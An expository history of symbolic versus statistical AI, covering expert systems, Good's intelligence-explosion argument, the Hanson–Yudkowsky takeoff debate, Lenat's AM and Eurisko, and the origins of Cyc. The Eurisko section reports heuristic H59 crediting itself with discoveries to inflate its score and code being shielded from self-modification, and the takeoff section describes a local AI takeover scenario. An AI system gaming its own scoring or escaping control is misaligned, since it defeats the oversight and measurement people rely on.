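# Hand-built knowledge bases and statistical learning as routes to general machine intelligence

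## Two ways to give a machine knowledge, and what takeoff means

A computer program can get knowledge of the world in two main ways. People can write facts and rules in a formal language, and a reasoning program can derive further facts from them. Alternatively, the program can adjust its internal numbers until it predicts a large body of examples well. Researchers call the first approach symbolic or knowledge-based AI and the second statistical or machine learning. Today's language models belong to the second. Since the 1980s, people have disagreed about which approach could lead to a generally intelligent machine. The most ambitious attempt at the first was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand.

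A second dispute developed alongside this one, mainly among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. They disagreed about whether an AI that could improve its own design would get far ahead of humanity in weeks or in decades, and whether one project would hold the gains or the whole economy would share them. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions at length on a blog in 2008.

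"General" in these arguments means breadth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the power to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many different fields without wasting computation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer events very effectively, but only on a chessboard. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson similarly describes a "smarter" machine as one that does a wide range of mental tasks better with the same resources. Neither definition requires consciousness or humanlike thinking.

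### Water in a glass, as logic

People know without looking it up that water runs out of a full glass turned upside down. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) used the glass of water on his lecture podium as an example. Everyone in the room knew, without needing the equations of fluid flow, that if he knocked it over the water would spill in a fraction of a second and would not splash ten feet.

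To give a program this knowledge by hand, someone writes statements such as these:

1. Every glass is an open container.
2. Water is a liquid.
3. If *x* is an open container, *y* is a liquid, *x* holds *y*, and *x* is upside down, then *y* runs out of *x*.

Each statement is an assertion, and the store of assertions is a knowledge base. The categories and relations used in the assertions (glass, container, liquid, holding, being upside down) make up its ontology. An inference engine is a program that derives new statements from old ones. If it is given the facts that G is a glass, W is some water, G holds W, and G is upside down, it uses the first assertion to derive that G is an open container and the second to derive that W is a liquid. All four conditions of the third assertion now hold, with G as *x* and W as *y*, so the engine adds the statement that W runs out of G.

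The engine only matches patterns, and it would work just as well if the words were nonsense. But anyone can inspect each step, and programs can use one assertion in several ways. If the water is still in the glass, the engine can infer that the glass is not upside down. A planning program that needs an empty glass can work backwards from that goal and find that it should turn the glass over.

The third assertion has exceptions. The water may be frozen, the glass may have a lid, or the scene may take place in orbit. In ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so the person who writes the assertion would have to list every exception in advance. McCarthy proposed a kind of reasoning that draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it when contrary facts arrive. For instance, it can conclude that a bird flies unless the bird is a penguin or an ostrich, and there may be exceptions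 to those exceptions. His method, circumscription, in effect treats things as normal unless the assertions force another conclusion. An engine of this sort can assume that a glass has no lid until someone enters one, but a person still has to think of lids as a possible exception.

### Expert systems

Expert systems are programs meant to embody the knowledge of a specialist in one field. In the 1970s, their builders avoided most of these difficulties by keeping to narrow subjects. Feigenbaum (1977) explained in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that his Stanford group thought a program's problem-solving power came mainly from specialist knowledge, and only very secondarily from its inference method. The group had learned early to keep the knowledge separate from the inference method. According to *Knowledge Engineering* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), the first version of DENDRAL, a program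 that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements, had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code. Every new element or isotope meant rewriting that code. Once the programmers moved such facts into a separate store, adding one became trivial.

PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests, shows how well this approach could work. Feigenbaum's team and a lung specialist in San Francisco worked through 100 cases and extracted 55 if-then rules. They ran these rules on the inference engine from MYCIN, an older medical program, after removing MYCIN's own rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert readings about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the team required. Agreement with an expert doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis was correct. The work took under 50 hours of the specialist's time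 and under ten person-weeks of engineering.

Even so, getting knowledge out of experts was slow and awkward. Feigenbaum wrote that much of it is private because the expert cannot state it; he "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The knowledge engineer, who interviews the expert and writes the rules, starts with far less understanding of the field. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, the vocabulary experts use to explain things to novices is probably too limited for expert work. Their MYCIN team therefore repeated a cycle in which the expert proposed a change, the engineer entered it and reran old cases to see what had broken, and the expert then tried new cases until something failed. The team had hoped that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. This was only partly possible, because some experts needed to see similar rules before they could put a number on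 their confidence in a new one, and sometimes they had to learn how the engine would use it.

MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, became the standard example of both the strength and the weakness of the approach. By McCarthy's account, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians when used as intended, and about as well as specialists. Yet he called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign when they reach their limits. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not doctors, illness or death. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course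 ended.

McCarthy left open whether a program in so narrow a field needs common sense of its own, since the physician using it would know to treat the diarrhoea. Many other applications clearly would need it. Buyers and the press were less careful about this difference, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, complained that the flamboyant names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had fed unrealistic expectations.

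If common sense was the missing part, one could try to write that down too, which was Cyc's plan. PUFF took at most about eight hours of combined work per rule, and at that rate a million assertions would take roughly 4,000 person-years. Everyday facts don't require a lung specialist, so each might take much less time. But PUFF had only 55 rules, which left few places where one rule could interfere with another, and a larger system could need more work per rule to resolve such conflicts.

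### The same fact as a set of numbers

A statistical learner starts from examples. For instance, a toy program might guess whether a sentence about a glass of water ends in "spilled" or "stayed". It stores one number, a weight, for each of four words: *upturned*, *upright*, *glass* and *water*. It adds the weights of the words that occur in the sentence and turns the sum *s* into a probability of "spilled" with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which gives one half when *s* is zero and approaches one as *s* grows. All weights start at zero. After each sentence, the program compares its guess with the true ending and moves the weight of every word present by half the error, up if the ending was "spilled" and down if it was "stayed".

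Suppose the first sentence has an upturned glass and water that spilled, and the second an upright glass and water that stayed. The numbers then move like this:

| | Start | After sentence 1 | After sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of *upturned* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight of *upright* | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Weight of *glass* | 0 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Weight of *water* | 0 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Probability of "spilled", upturned glass | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
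| Probability of "spilled", upright glass | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

After two sentences, the program begins to distinguish the cases. With many more similar sentences, the weight on *upturned* rises, the weight on *upright* falls, and the weights on the two words that occur in every sentence stay near zero. Nobody has told the program anything about containers or liquids, and nobody had to be able to state the rule, which is attractive after Feigenbaum's experience with experts. A language model does something similar with billions of weights and its whole vocabulary as possible continuations.

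A statistical learner needs a great many examples and must do computation on each one. The trained system is also hard to inspect, because no single weight stores a fact such as "water spills", and an engineer cannot correct one belief by editing one line.

An older objection came from McCarthy, who pointed out that the learning programs of the 1950s could only tune numerical parameters, and that some kinds of good play in Arthur Samuel's checkers program did not correspond to any setting of them. The toy learner has the same defect. Suppose it has a fifth word, *not*, and must also handle "not upturned" and "not upright". Let *u*, *r* and *n* be the weights of *upturned*, *upright* and *not*, and let *b* be the combined weight of *glass* and *water*. "Upturned" and "not upright" should both end in "spilled", so *u* + *b* and *n* + *r* + *b* must both be positive, and so must their sum. "Upright"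 and "not upturned" should both end in "stayed", so *r* + *b* and *n* + *u* + *b* must both be negative, and so must their sum. But both sums equal *u* + *r* + *n* + 2*b*, which cannot be positive and negative at once, so no amount of data would let the learner get all four cases right. Neural networks avoid this problem by placing further units between the words and the answer, but they then have many more weights to set.

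Text might also contain too few examples of common sense to learn from, because writers leave out what every reader already knows.

### Good's argument

The idea of a machine that improves itself predates the dispute over Cyc. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is its classic statement, written by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which puts him closer to the learning camp, but his argument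 applies to a machine of any design.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The weak step is from "better" to "explosion". A machine might design a slightly better successor, which manages a smaller improvement, and so on until progress all but stops. Yudkowsky, who accepted the conclusion, treated this as the open question and framed it in terms of returns on reinvestment. In a simplified version, let *k* be the size of each gain in ability relative to the gain before it. Good's definition does not determine *k*. If *k* is 0.5, all the later gains together add up to no more than the first. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth gain is over a hundred times the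 first.

### Speed and locality

Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A "hard" takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a "soft" one lasts years or decades. The duration depends on *k* and on how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, without claiming that AI must behave the same way. Each generation of neutrons was only 1.0006 times the size of the last, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached that ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI could complete a round of improvement quickly by rewriting software or renting more servers, but building a chip factory would take much longer.

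Locality is a separate matter, and means how far the gains stay inside one project. Hanson described and rejected a local explosion in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources by world standards. Within days to months, they become better than everyone else combined at innovation, or at stealing resources, and take over. The debaters called a takeoff this fast and concentrated "foom". The alternative is that many firms and AIs improve together, selling to and copying each other.

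A takeoff can be fast without being local, though people often treat the two questions as one. Yudkowsky reported that Hanson himself predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. Locality matters most to people worried about an AI's goals, because if one project gets ahead of the whole world, its machine's goals may determine the outcome for everyone.

### Why the two disputes are linked

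Hanson supplied the connecting idea, which he called "lumpy design," in a post on what lets one competitor outrun the rest, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, relative to many small ones, the more competitors' results vary. If general intelligence rests on a few insights about how to build a mind, a small team could find them, keep them secret and see its machine improve at nearly everything at once. No single discovery would put anyone far ahead if general intelligence instead rests on knowing an enormous number of particular things, because many people would have to gather them and rivals would hold pieces of their own.

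Hanson took the second view. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduced, he wrote that brains are like cities and ecosystems in that "architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail". The builders of expert systems had reached a similar position through engineering. Feigenbaum quoted Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert, who said the field had shifted from searching for a few powerful techniques to working out how to represent large amounts of knowledge. So anyone who thinks Cyc's builders were right about what intelligence consists of has a reason to doubt foom.

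Learning weakens this link, however, because a learning method can be short enough for one team to discover even when what it learns is a mass of detail. An AI that took in that detail at machine speed would not need decades of manual entry, so even a mind made mostly of content could leap ahead. But if learning requires more text and computing power than a small team can obtain, the leading project has to be large, which makes it harder to hide. Insights also leak, and a team that keeps its secret for a month has about a month's lead. The value of that lead depends on how fast the team's machine improves in the meantime.

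## AM and Eurisko: programs that rewrote their own rules, 1976–1984

Before he began Cyc, Douglas Lenat tried to write programs that could discover knowledge on their own. His first discovery program, AM, built new mathematical concepts from old ones using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. Its successor, Eurisko, could also apply its heuristics to one another, which brought it closer to the self-improving machine that Good had described. Both programs started well and then slowed down, and Lenat's explanation of the slowdown led him to Cyc.

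### How AM worked

AM was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford University. The program started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality, but had no concept of a number or a proof (Lenat, 1976). It stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots for different kinds of information. There were 25 kinds of slot, including the concept's definition, examples of it, more general versions of it, and its "worth", a number for how promising it was. The definition was a short program that returned true for anything that fell under the concept and false for anything else. Most other slots were empty at the start, and all AM did was fill them in.

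AM chose what to do next from an agenda, a list of possible tasks such as "fill in examples of set equality". Each task came with reasons for doing it, from which AM computed a rating. The program took the highest-rated task and looked up the heuristics that applied to it. It had about 250 heuristics, each attached to a concept. A heuristic attached to a general concept also applied to everything under it, so one written for predicates (tests that return true or false) could work on set equality. Running a heuristic could fill a slot, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. Every new concept brought some two dozen empty slots, so the number of possible tasks grew quickly, and the heuristics had to reject dull tasks as well as suggest new ones.

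### From sets to prime numbers

AM's best-known chain of discoveries ran from sets to prime numbers:

1. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic said that if ten times as many objects fail a test as pass it, a weaker test might be more interesting. Weakening set equality produced a test for whether two collections have the same length.
2. If only length matters, one standard collection can stand for all collections of that length. A row of five identical marks, for instance, can serve as the number five. Operations on collections then become arithmetic, since joining two rows adds their lengths.
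3. Once AM had multiplication, it applied the heuristic "if a function is interesting, consider its inverse". Running multiplication backwards gives the divisors of a number. For 12, they are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12.
4. Another heuristic said that if a function's results can be put in order, the inputs that give extreme results are worth studying. AM ordered the lists of divisors by length. Apart from 1, whose only divisor is itself, the shortest lists belong to 2, 3, 5, 7 and the other primes, with two entries each.

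The same heuristic also led AM to the other extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat didn't know that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them decades earlier. AM later conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. It could not prove this because Lenat had not designed it to do proofs.

AM also produced plenty of rubbish. It once combined equality with insertion and got an operation that tests whether *x* equals *y* and then puts the answer, true or false, into the set *z*. Lenat watched the runs and gave familiar names to concepts he recognised, so a person had to recognise that a certain frame held the primes. By Lenat's own account, AM found no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own.

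One objection to AM is that Lenat had built the answers into it. He had collected heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries to rules that could have produced them, and his thesis uses the primes as its example. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram recalls meeting Lenat in the early 1980s, asking what he had put in and what had come out, and coming away unconvinced. Lenat later acknowledged that his heuristics might be known mathematics in disguise, but he strongly doubted it. His best evidence was an experiment in which he gave AM a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry. AM was almost as productive there as in its original field, which would be surprising if the heuristics only encoded a path to the primes. But plane geometry is also old and well-explored, so the experiment does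 not rule out that the heuristics encoded known mathematics.

### Why AM slowed down

Lenat estimated that each of AM's discoveries had needed about two dozen heuristics and that each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries. With *N* heuristics and *D* discoveries, counting the contributions both ways gives 24*N* = 24*D*, so *D* = *N*. A few hundred heuristics therefore gave a few hundred discoveries. When Lenat added more heuristics by hand, AM made some further progress and then stalled again. The arithmetic describes a finished run but doesn't explain why a heuristic should stop being useful after two dozen successes.

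Lenat's main explanation was the programming language. AM worked on mathematical ideas by changing and combining the short programs that defined them. These were written in Lisp, where programs have the same form as data and can easily edit one another. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a set of sets, whose definition in English is roughly "*s* is a set, and every member of *s* is a set". If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it got a list of lists, which is also a valid concept. McCarthy had based Lisp on the mathematics of functions, so many mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp, and a small edit to one often produces another.

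*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) centres on this fit between Lisp and mathematics. Its account also explains why AM stalled. As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits to code that long seldom produced anything useful. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

Lenat and Brown also admitted in the 1984 paper that some of AM's heuristic knowledge was hidden in its code. The code included tests for things like "similar to" and "not often", which Lenat had treated as trivial. While writing the paper, they realised that these tests contained a great deal of heuristic knowledge, because Lenat had relied on the structure of elementary mathematics to keep them simple. Some of AM's ability therefore came from choices that were not in its list of 250 heuristics.

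### Turning heuristics on heuristics

If AM stalled for lack of new heuristics, the natural remedy was to have the program discover those too. Lenat began trying this in 1976 by applying AM's heuristics to each other, but the results were repeatedly terrible. Some of the heuristics' "if" and "then" parts ran to more than a page of Lisp. The problem that had stopped AM after a long run was now present from the start.

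Eurisko broke each heuristic into many small slots. One slot held a quick check of whether the rule might be relevant, another held a slower check of whether it was, and others held the concepts to define or the messages to print. Over about six years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to make sense again. Eurisko also defined new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

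A heuristic was now a concept like any other, with a worth and a record of its successes and the resources it used. Lenat describes one, H12, that had been useful many times. Another rule favoured generalising operations with a good record, so Eurisko made a copy of H12 whose quick relevance check joined its conditions with "or" instead of "and". The copy passed this check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of the new rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results, and the rule about "and" and "or" survived.

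Lenat first tried Eurisko on mathematics, with 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's heuristics had done. In about 500 hours of running, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics. One was that a program that will need the inverse of a function even once should usually look for a fast way to compute that inverse. Eurisko derived this from the contrast between multiplying, which was quick, and finding factors, which was slow. But it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

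These figures allow a crude comparison with Good's argument. Fifty heuristics yielded 11 new ones, a ratio of about 0.2. If each new batch produced another a fifth of its size, all later batches together would add only about three more heuristics. The length of the run was arbitrary and heuristics differ in value, so the true ratio could be higher. Still, a program can improve its own methods without coming close to an intelligence explosion.

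Lenat also gave a reason why improvement might get harder at each level. Testing a heuristic took roughly ten times the effort of testing an ordinary concept, because Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic was useful. A rule for finding heuristics would presumably take even more effort to test.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a competition based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Most battles involve few tactical decisions, so the designs largely determine the result. Each ship has about 50 parameters, so trying every possible fleet is impossible.

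Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including weapons, armour and damage, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle, and compared the winning fleet with the losing one. From the differences it made up several rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and, if more than one was left, built further fleets to decide between them. The surviving rules guided the next changes. One of the most general was to choose a value just short of the extreme.

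Eurisko's final 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were of one type, slow and heavily armoured with many small missile weapons. Most of the other entrants brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns, much like the fleet Eurisko had started with. In a typical battle, the first exchange cut the opponent from 20 ships to 15 and Eurisko from 96 to 81. The next left 11 against 70, and after two more it was 1 against 46. Opponents soon began to resign after a round or two, and one did some calculations and gave up before firing a shot.

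The fleet also included a small, very agile ship with no useful weapons. The idea came from a simulation in which one side had only a lifeboat left and the enemy could not hit it, round after round. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet was losing, he could leave only this ship in the front line, repair the others behind it and start again. He could repeat this until he won. The opponent checked the numbers and surrendered.

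Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before that tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, banning repairs among other things. Many of Eurisko's best designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics for the game still held. Eurisko used them to design a nearly opposite fleet, fast and completely unarmoured, which won in 1982. The second win is better evidence of learning than the first, because Eurisko had to apply heuristics from one set of rules to another.

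Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he spotted errors that would have wasted huge amounts of time. By 1983 Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours on fleet design. About every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. The 60/40 split is only his estimate, and he reported no comparison run without the morning selection. Another entrant came second in 1981 with a similar but less extreme fleet, so other players could also come up with the main idea.

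Lenat also admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in a rulebook and had learned little about naval warfare. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

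Eurisko's other success was in designing three-dimensional computer chips, which was also a new field with few human experts. It found a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. About one in 500 of the candidates it examined was interesting, so the search was practical for a computer but too long for a person to do by hand. In both fields Eurisko could test its ideas on the computer. Lenat warned that a discovery program can't get beyond the knowledge in its simulator, so a program given a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

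### Rules that could change their own scores

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see why it rated so highly. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and Eurisko then raised H59's worth as if it had helped.

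This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat finally put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the program could not change. Another bug arose during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised" experiment, when Eurisko created a heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The bug fixed itself because this heuristic was also machine-made and was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

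Eurisko was much better at improving fleets than at improving its own code. Lisp has a fast test for whether two things are the same object in memory and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko sometimes replaced the slow test with the fast one in its own code, which occasionally improved the program but usually introduced a bug. Lenat had also written the program's main control loop as a set of concepts so that Eurisko could modify it, and every such modification caused errors. He concluded that large programs have thousands of parts in an unstable balance, so a random change is likely to break something. Despite these failures, transhumanists later treated Eurisko as an early example of a self-improving machine.

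Eventually Eurisko stalled too, because the heuristics it needed for finding new heuristics also ran out of useful applications. Lenat could have written rules for a still higher level by hand, and they might have multiplied the total number of discoveries. But he expected the program would then have stalled in the same way, only later.

### Could anyone check the results?

AM made a great impression at first. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that it had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep" with amazingly simple methods. But other researchers could examine AM only through Lenat's descriptions, because he had not published the code.

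Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of what was wrong with AI research. They argued that too much of the field consisted of impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear, which gave other researchers no firm basis for further work. They found Lenat's account of AM inconsistent. His thesis described a very simple control loop, in which AM picks the best task and runs the relevant heuristics, but other passages implied something more complicated. This mattered because Lenat attributed AM's results to the heuristics, and a complicated control loop might have been partly responsible. Many of the published heuristics were also too vague to program. For example, one heuristic treats a certain kind of conjecture as interesting if it is "frequently used", without specifying how often that is or how much more interesting it becomes.

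Lenat and Brown replied in the same year. They attributed many of the complaints to misreading, and others to detail lost when Lenat turned long pieces of code into short English phrases. They wrote that the code behind phrases such as "not very often" was mostly quite trivial. They accepted that the thesis contained some real inconsistencies, which they blamed on daily changes to the program while Lenat was writing, often made just to save memory. They also conceded that he should have provided the code.

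The reply answers the suggestion that something clever was hidden in the vague phrases, but it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's admission that these simple tests contained a lot of knowledge about mathematics. If they did, readers needed to see them. Lenat's thesis does report some experiments of the kind that could have shown which parts mattered. AM kept working despite many sorts of "de-tuning", for instance, while a few concepts such as equality had an enormous effect on its behaviour. In a later post to an internet discussion group, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich still called AM a "methodological failure", because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed.

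Haase came closest to an independent check with Cyrano, a rethought version of Eurisko that he wrote at MIT. Like AM, it went from operations on sets to numbers and then to operations on numbers, so that part of AM's path did not depend on a quirk of Lenat's code. Cyrano did not show that the method could keep making discoveries.

Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copy of the original code, and it turned up only after his death in 2023. A programmer known as White_Flame describes the search in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. It began with a line in Lenat's thesis that tells readers which files to take if they want to "steal AM". White_Flame looked up the file names and found Lenat's old directories in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, where a password had protected them during his lifetime. They held AM, Eurisko and files for the Traveller game. Another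 programmer then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes". *EURISKO*, by seveno4, explains how to load it in a revived version of the Lisp dialect Lenat used.

The recovery rules out the suspicion that the programs never existed in working form. People can also now read the control loop and the vague tests that Ritchie and Hanna asked about, although White_Flame found the code dense and often uncommented. The tournament wins are harder to reconstruct. Each Eurisko concept has a slot recording whether a person or another heuristic created it, so a complete set of files from 1981 could show which fleet rules the program had made. But Lenat did much of the later work at Xerox in a running copy of the system that he saved and changed for years, and that copy is probably lost. Even a full record of the surviving rules might not include the ones he deleted each morning.

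### The lesson Lenat drew

In 1983 Lenat still put most of the blame on representation. He wrote that discovering new heuristics was important, but that a suitable way to write down knowledge was even more necessary. He also noticed that Eurisko had learned very little about its users, which he said was unsurprising because it had no deep model of how people use computer programs. This second observation became the basis of his later view.

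Lenat argued that people don't run out of ideas as Eurisko did, because they can draw on a huge stock of ordinary knowledge, often by analogy. A doctor who knows something about armies, for example, might think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds an enemy. Eurisko once made a similar connection when it made its fleets symmetrical because symmetry had worked well in chip design, but it knew about only a handful of subjects. Its Traveller wins suggest that ignorance can sometimes help, at least where the rules are artificial and a computer can test thousands of guesses in simulation. In most of the world, where no such simulation is available, a program that knows little has few good guesses to make and few ways to recognise a promising result, so it learns slowly. Lenat concluded that someone had to give the machine a large stock of common sense before it could learn much by itself,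 and Cyc was his attempt to supply it.

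## Cyc: coding common sense by hand, 1984–1995

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to give a machine the ordinary knowledge that he thought Eurisko had lacked. The idea grew out of plans for a computerised encyclopedia at Atari, and the name comes from "encyclopedia", but most of what his team wrote down is too obvious to appear in one. The examples in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) include that people have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

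Lenat expected people to type in such facts only until the knowledge base was large enough for Cyc to learn mainly by reading. Later, Cyc was supposed to learn by doing its own research.

### The case for knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, set out the theory behind the project. Its first part, which they called the Knowledge Principle, was Feigenbaum's earlier view that specialist knowledge matters more than the inference method. Their best evidence came from DENDRAL, the chemistry program. It had to find the structure of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, and each further kind of knowledge left it fewer structures to consider:

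| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

With one candidate left, the program's search method hardly matters. The last row slightly exaggerates the effect of knowledge, because the resonance rules also gave the program more measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and proposed that intelligence needs no undiscovered reasoning method, because strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge.

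DENDRAL's knowledge was limited to chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum added the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that to handle unexpected situations, an intelligent system must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then think of leaks and blockages in water pipes, and finally hit the device. A program that diagnoses skin diseases has no other knowledge to fall back on, and might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

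They also thought expert systems could not work together without this shared background. Suppose someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still handle large parts but small ones might fall through. A factory scheduling program probably wouldn't represent the base plate, because its builders included only what scheduling normally requires.

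Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that they had not called breadth a principle because they had less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

### When learning would overtake typing

Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded from Eurisko's slowdown that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. People usually learn something new by connecting it to something similar they already know. This is quick, though it can go wrong, as when a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. The same method makes it easier to enter knowledge by hand. To describe Britannia metal, an alloy, a person could copy the entry for pewter and change the details that differ.

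In a simple model of the plan, the system knows *K* things, people enter *h* more each year, and the system learns another *gK* each year for itself. For its own learning to overtake manual entry, *K* must pass *h*/*g*. After that, knowledge grows roughly exponentially until the system has learned what humanity already knows.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames would be enough to make a significant difference. They expected it to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade, equivalent to 20 people entering a total of 100,000 frames a year. For the crossover to come at half a million frames, *g* would have to be 0.2, meaning that a system of that size could learn 100,000 frames a year without help. If *g* was small, no team could type fast enough to reach the crossover, and nobody had measured *g*. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew their learning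 curves without numbers, and wrote that every existing program, including Eurisko, was so near the start that its curve looked flat.

Lenat and Feigenbaum based their figure of a million on three rough calculations. The Cyc team expected 30,000 encyclopedia articles to need about 30 frames each. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. The three results agree well, but they are counts of different things, and Lenat and Feigenbaum set aside much larger estimates based on brain cells and mental images. They thought 20 to 50 percent of the million might be enough.

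They planned to spend about a decade on hand entry and about another on learning from text, after which they hoped to have "a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". The system would then have to make its own discoveries, because nobody could tell it the next fact. They said they would have to reach that point to find out whether discovery would speed up or slow down. Good's argument has the same uncertainty. The Cyc plan therefore combined a slow, manual start with possible rapid self-improvement later.

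Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) gave the more detailed schedule in *CYC*. The founding team would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, one of each main type. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying and editing. Lenat and his coauthors estimated the total effort at about 150 person-years, assuming each person encoded one paragraph per day.

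### Finding the unstated facts

One of the first articles the team encoded was about coke, the hard grey fuel made by heating coal without air. The stated facts were easy to encode, and the team then asked what the writer had assumed every reader already knew. For instance, the writer assumed readers knew that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people group fuels by use rather than appearance. Readers also had to know that nobody would make coke and use it to extract metal unless the metal was worth more than the coke and the ore. Lenat and colleagues were surprised by how often this unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

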